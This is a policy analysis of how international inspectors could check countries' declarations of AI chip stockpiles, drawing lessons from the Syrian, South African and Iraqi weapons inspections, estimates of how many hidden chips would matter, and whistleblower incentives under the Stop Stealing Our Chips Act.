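Governments have more reason to lie than most laboratories do, and are better able to. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country must declare the location and quantity of its chemical weapons, and any production facilities it has had since 1946, within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for it. The production history lets inspectors compare what the country could have made with what it says it has.

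Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. An international operation had removed the declared stock by June 2014, despite the civil war.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the treaty, set up a team that year to investigate gaps in the declaration. Over the following decade Syria amended its declaration more than a dozen times, adding facilities and activities it had left out. Inspectors found traces of nerve agents or related chemicals in samples that the declared programme did not explain. By late 2024 the team had raised 26 issues, of which 19 remained unresolved. After the Assad government fell that December, the organisation said that more than 100 other sites might have been involved in the programme.

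An honest company with 50,000 chips would probably have to correct its first declaration several times, so an amendment isn't proof of bad faith. Syria's amendments were suspicious because they so often followed questions or evidence from inspectors. A chip authority could record whether the holder made each correction unprompted or only after an inspector had found something. It should worry more about one undeclared server found by an inspector than about ten that the owner reports.

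Even with these gaps, the declaration led to the destruction of 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and gave investigators a written account to test. But other governments still could not be sure that Syria had nothing left, and an international investigation later found Syria responsible for a sarin attack in April 2017.

### South Africa's uranium

South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and dismantled them before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. Later that year it gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) an inventory of its nuclear material but did not publicly admit that it had built weapons until March 1993. Inspectors had to determine whether it had kept enough highly enriched uranium for another bomb.

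They did this partly by reconstructing the enrichment plant's history from its operating records. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. Enrichment concentrates that isotope in a small amount of product and leaves a much larger amount of waste, called tails, that contains less of it. None of the isotope disappears, so the amount in the natural uranium should equal the total in the product, the tails and any losses.

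In a hypothetical example, a plant processed 100 tonnes of natural uranium containing 710 kilograms of uranium-235. If the tails (the leftover uranium) average 0.40% uranium-235, they contain about 400 kilograms of it, so the product should contain about 310. If the owner declares only 200, inspectors know something is wrong. But if the tails actually average 0.42%, the product should contain about 290 kilograms. An error of 0.02 percentage points in measuring the tails changes the estimate by 20 kilograms, close to the 25 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for a possible bomb.

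South Africa's figures did not seem to match at first either, so inspectors went back through the records with the plant's staff. The IAEA eventually concluded that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have produced. It also examined records of how the weapons had been dismantled, interviewed people who had worked on the programme, and visited the shafts South Africa had dug for nuclear tests.

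### Why inspectors believed South Africa

South Africa had decided to give up its nuclear weapons before inspectors arrived and wanted other countries to believe it, so it let inspectors visit places that were not on its original declaration. Syria was fighting a war, had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat, and gave explanations that inspectors repeatedly found inadequate. South Africa's production records also let the IAEA calculate what should exist. Syria's records had gaps, so inspectors had to rely on samples and testimony that its government disputed.

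A country that scrapped its undeclared chips without witnesses or good records could find that nobody believed it. Iraq secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons in 1991 but kept poor evidence of having done so, and inspectors spent years unable to confirm its account. Suspicion that it still had such weapons became the main public justification for the American-led invasion in 2003. Searches after the invasion found no stockpiles.

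For most chips, the production records of TSMC and its customers would be the equivalent of the enrichment plant's records, and an authority could reconcile them with sales and declarations. Foreign governments would find it harder to check China's own chip production. They might have to estimate it from the number of silicon wafers each factory had processed and the yield, which is the share of chips that work. If a factory made a million chips and inspectors assumed a yield of 40% when it was really 45%, they would expect 400,000 working chips instead of 450,000 and could miss 50,000.

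South Africa may also be an unusually favourable case. Its programme was small and had already ended, and the country had enriched the uranium for its bombs at a single plant. A government whose AI companies were still competing with foreign rivals would have much more to protect from inspectors and much more to gain by cheating.

### How small a gap can matter

A declaration can be 99% complete and still leave out a dangerous amount. Take a country with one million H100s. Stocks of this size are realistic, since the US Commerce Department approved the export of about 880,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies in the six months to May 2026, according to congressional records described by Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). (The approvals do not establish that all the chips arrived.)

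The table shows what the country could do with the chips it left out. It assumes, as before, that each H100 runs at half its peak 8-bit speed and that all the hidden chips can work together.

| Share undeclared | Chips hidden | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to match the largest training runs of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 5.6 hours | 4 months |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1.2 days | 1.6 years |
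| 0.1% | 1,000 | 12 days | 16 years |
| 0.01% | 100 | 4 months | 160 years |

How complete the declaration has to be depends on what other governments want to prevent. To stop the country from secretly matching the largest runs of 2025 within a year, they would need to be sure it had hidden fewer than about 16,000 chips, so a declaration 98.4% complete would be enough. To keep it from reaching the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP within a year, they could tolerate only about 32 hidden chips. The declaration would then have to be 99.997% complete, which seems unlikely for any inventory of this kind.

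For the same reason, an agreement should not set its standard as a percentage. A country with 20,000 chips that omitted 5% would be hiding 1,000, while a country with a million chips that omitted only 1% would be hiding 10,000. It would be better for the parties to agree on the largest hidden cluster they could all accept, and then ask whether the available checks would find it.

### Looking for chips that nobody declared

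Inspectors can count the chips at a declared data centre, but someone hiding chips would probably keep them elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that governments may have to monitor fairly small sites too, because distributed training could combine several groups of around 5,000 chips.

This would take many more inspectors than the United States now has abroad. In the 2025 fiscal year, BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries on the users of all kinds of controlled exports, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. At that pace, BIS would need more than five years to visit 10,000 sites once, even if it checked only chips.

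Electricity records could help inspectors find suspicious buildings, but they are less helpful for detecting undeclared chips at a declared site. Twenty thousand H100s draw about 14 megawatts before cooling. If inspectors can predict the site's consumption only to within 5%, an extra 1,000 chips could go unnoticed. Counting the chips by hand would be slower but more reliable.

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member to demand a challenge inspection of a suspected site in another member's territory. The host cannot refuse, but it can protect unrelated secrets, for example by covering equipment. It can also take up to 108 hours after the inspectors land to let them inside, although monitoring of vehicles leaving the site starts sooner. A similar rule for chips would need a shorter delay because workers could unplug and remove a few hundred servers in four days, although an empty hall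 with several megawatts of cooling would still look suspicious.

No government appears to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. A request is a public accusation, may reveal how the accuser got its information, and is embarrassing if inspectors find nothing. Governments might request these inspections more readily if an agreement also provided for a set number of short-notice visits each year that did not require an accusation.

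Interviews can help inspectors decide where to look. Inspectors could question technicians separately about deliveries, night shifts and missing racks, and compare the answers with the declaration. Interviews are less promising if a government official sits in on each one. In Iraq, inspectors learned much more after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run weapons programmes, defected in August 1995. Iraq then admitted that it had put biological agents into weapons, and handed over a large number of documents.

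If other governments look for undeclared chips and find none, they should be more confident that the declaration is complete, but how much more depends on how likely their checks were to find hidden chips. Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that a country has hidden a cluster of 10,000 chips, and believe their checks would find such a cluster 70% of the time. If the checks find nothing, the probability of a hidden cluster falls to (0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8), or about 7%. If the checks would find it 95% of the time, the probability falls to about 1%. These detection rates would be guesses unless governments tested them, perhaps by hiding chips in their own countries and sending a separate team to look for them.

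### What 30 whistleblowers have in common

An employee who knows about a hidden cluster could save inspectors much of this work. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined cases from 1978 to 2020 to learn what leads such people to speak. They drew the cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and gathered information on each from interviews and news reports.

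At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and about 80% of those insiders were mid-level employees or executives. At least 87% seemed to have a moral motive, while money played a part in 27% of cases, even though rewards were rarely available. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and four of the 30 received death threats. (The ranges reflect cases with missing information.)

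These results suggest that protecting people may matter at least as much as paying them. But most of the organisations had more than 10,000 employees, so the results may not apply to a start-up with three people and 20 chips.

The study cannot show how likely an employee is to report a hidden cluster. As Beri and Baker acknowledge, it includes only people who spoke up successfully, and mostly famous ones. For every engineer who reported wrongdoing, 50 may have kept quiet. The 5% chance per employee used earlier to illustrate the risk to a company is therefore still invented.

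Whistleblowers may also come forward too late. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported what they knew within a year of discovering it, but half of them initially told someone inside the organisation. Ongoing wrongdoing with a known end date typically lasted about three years. Three years might be soon enough to uncover a stockpile of undeclared chips, but 10,000 hidden H100s could break the MIRI draft's training limit in little more than a day. An authority would therefore want employees to report suspicious purchases and construction work before anyone had switched on the chips.

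### Paying for tips

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward people who report export violations, as CNAS wants. Whistleblowers whose original information led to a fine would receive 10% to 30% of the money collected, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). BIS would have to set up a secure reporting platform, open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, and update the whistleblower every 30 days. The bill would also protect whistleblowers from retaliation by their employers.

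The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026. A House committee had approved its own version in April, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025), but the full House does not appear to have voted on it by early December. Eastland reported that congressional leaders had agreed to include three chip measures in the annual defence package, and this bill is not one of them. Some whistleblowers may already be able to seek a reward another way, since a Justice Department pilot programme accepts tips about export violations (National Law Review, *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations*).

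Supporters point to the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, the model for the bill. In *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, IAPS, a think tank that favours the bill, credits that programme with helping to generate more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade. IAPS expects the chip programme to pay for itself too. That seems plausible for large companies that can pay their fines, but a smuggler's shell company may have no money left when investigators reach it, which would make a share of its fine worthless.

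The rewards would also not cover many of the holdings a register is meant to find. Under the House version, a tip would earn a reward only if it led to a fine of more than $1 million, according to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. An employee who reported 20 undeclared H100s at a start-up would probably get nothing. The bill would cover American chips that had never been exported illegally only if Congress extended it to violations of a new registration law. A fixed reward for each undeclared chip would fill both gaps, though the authority would need to make sure people weren't planting chips to report them.

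A share of a fine is least useful when a government is hiding the chips. The House version would let foreigners claim rewards, but a technician at a secret Chinese state cluster could not collect part of a fine that China would never pay. Beri and Baker suggest offering foreign whistleblowers S visas, which the United States gives to informants. Combined with a fixed payment, a visa might persuade a technician who could leave the country safely, but it would be less likely to persuade one whose family had to stay behind.
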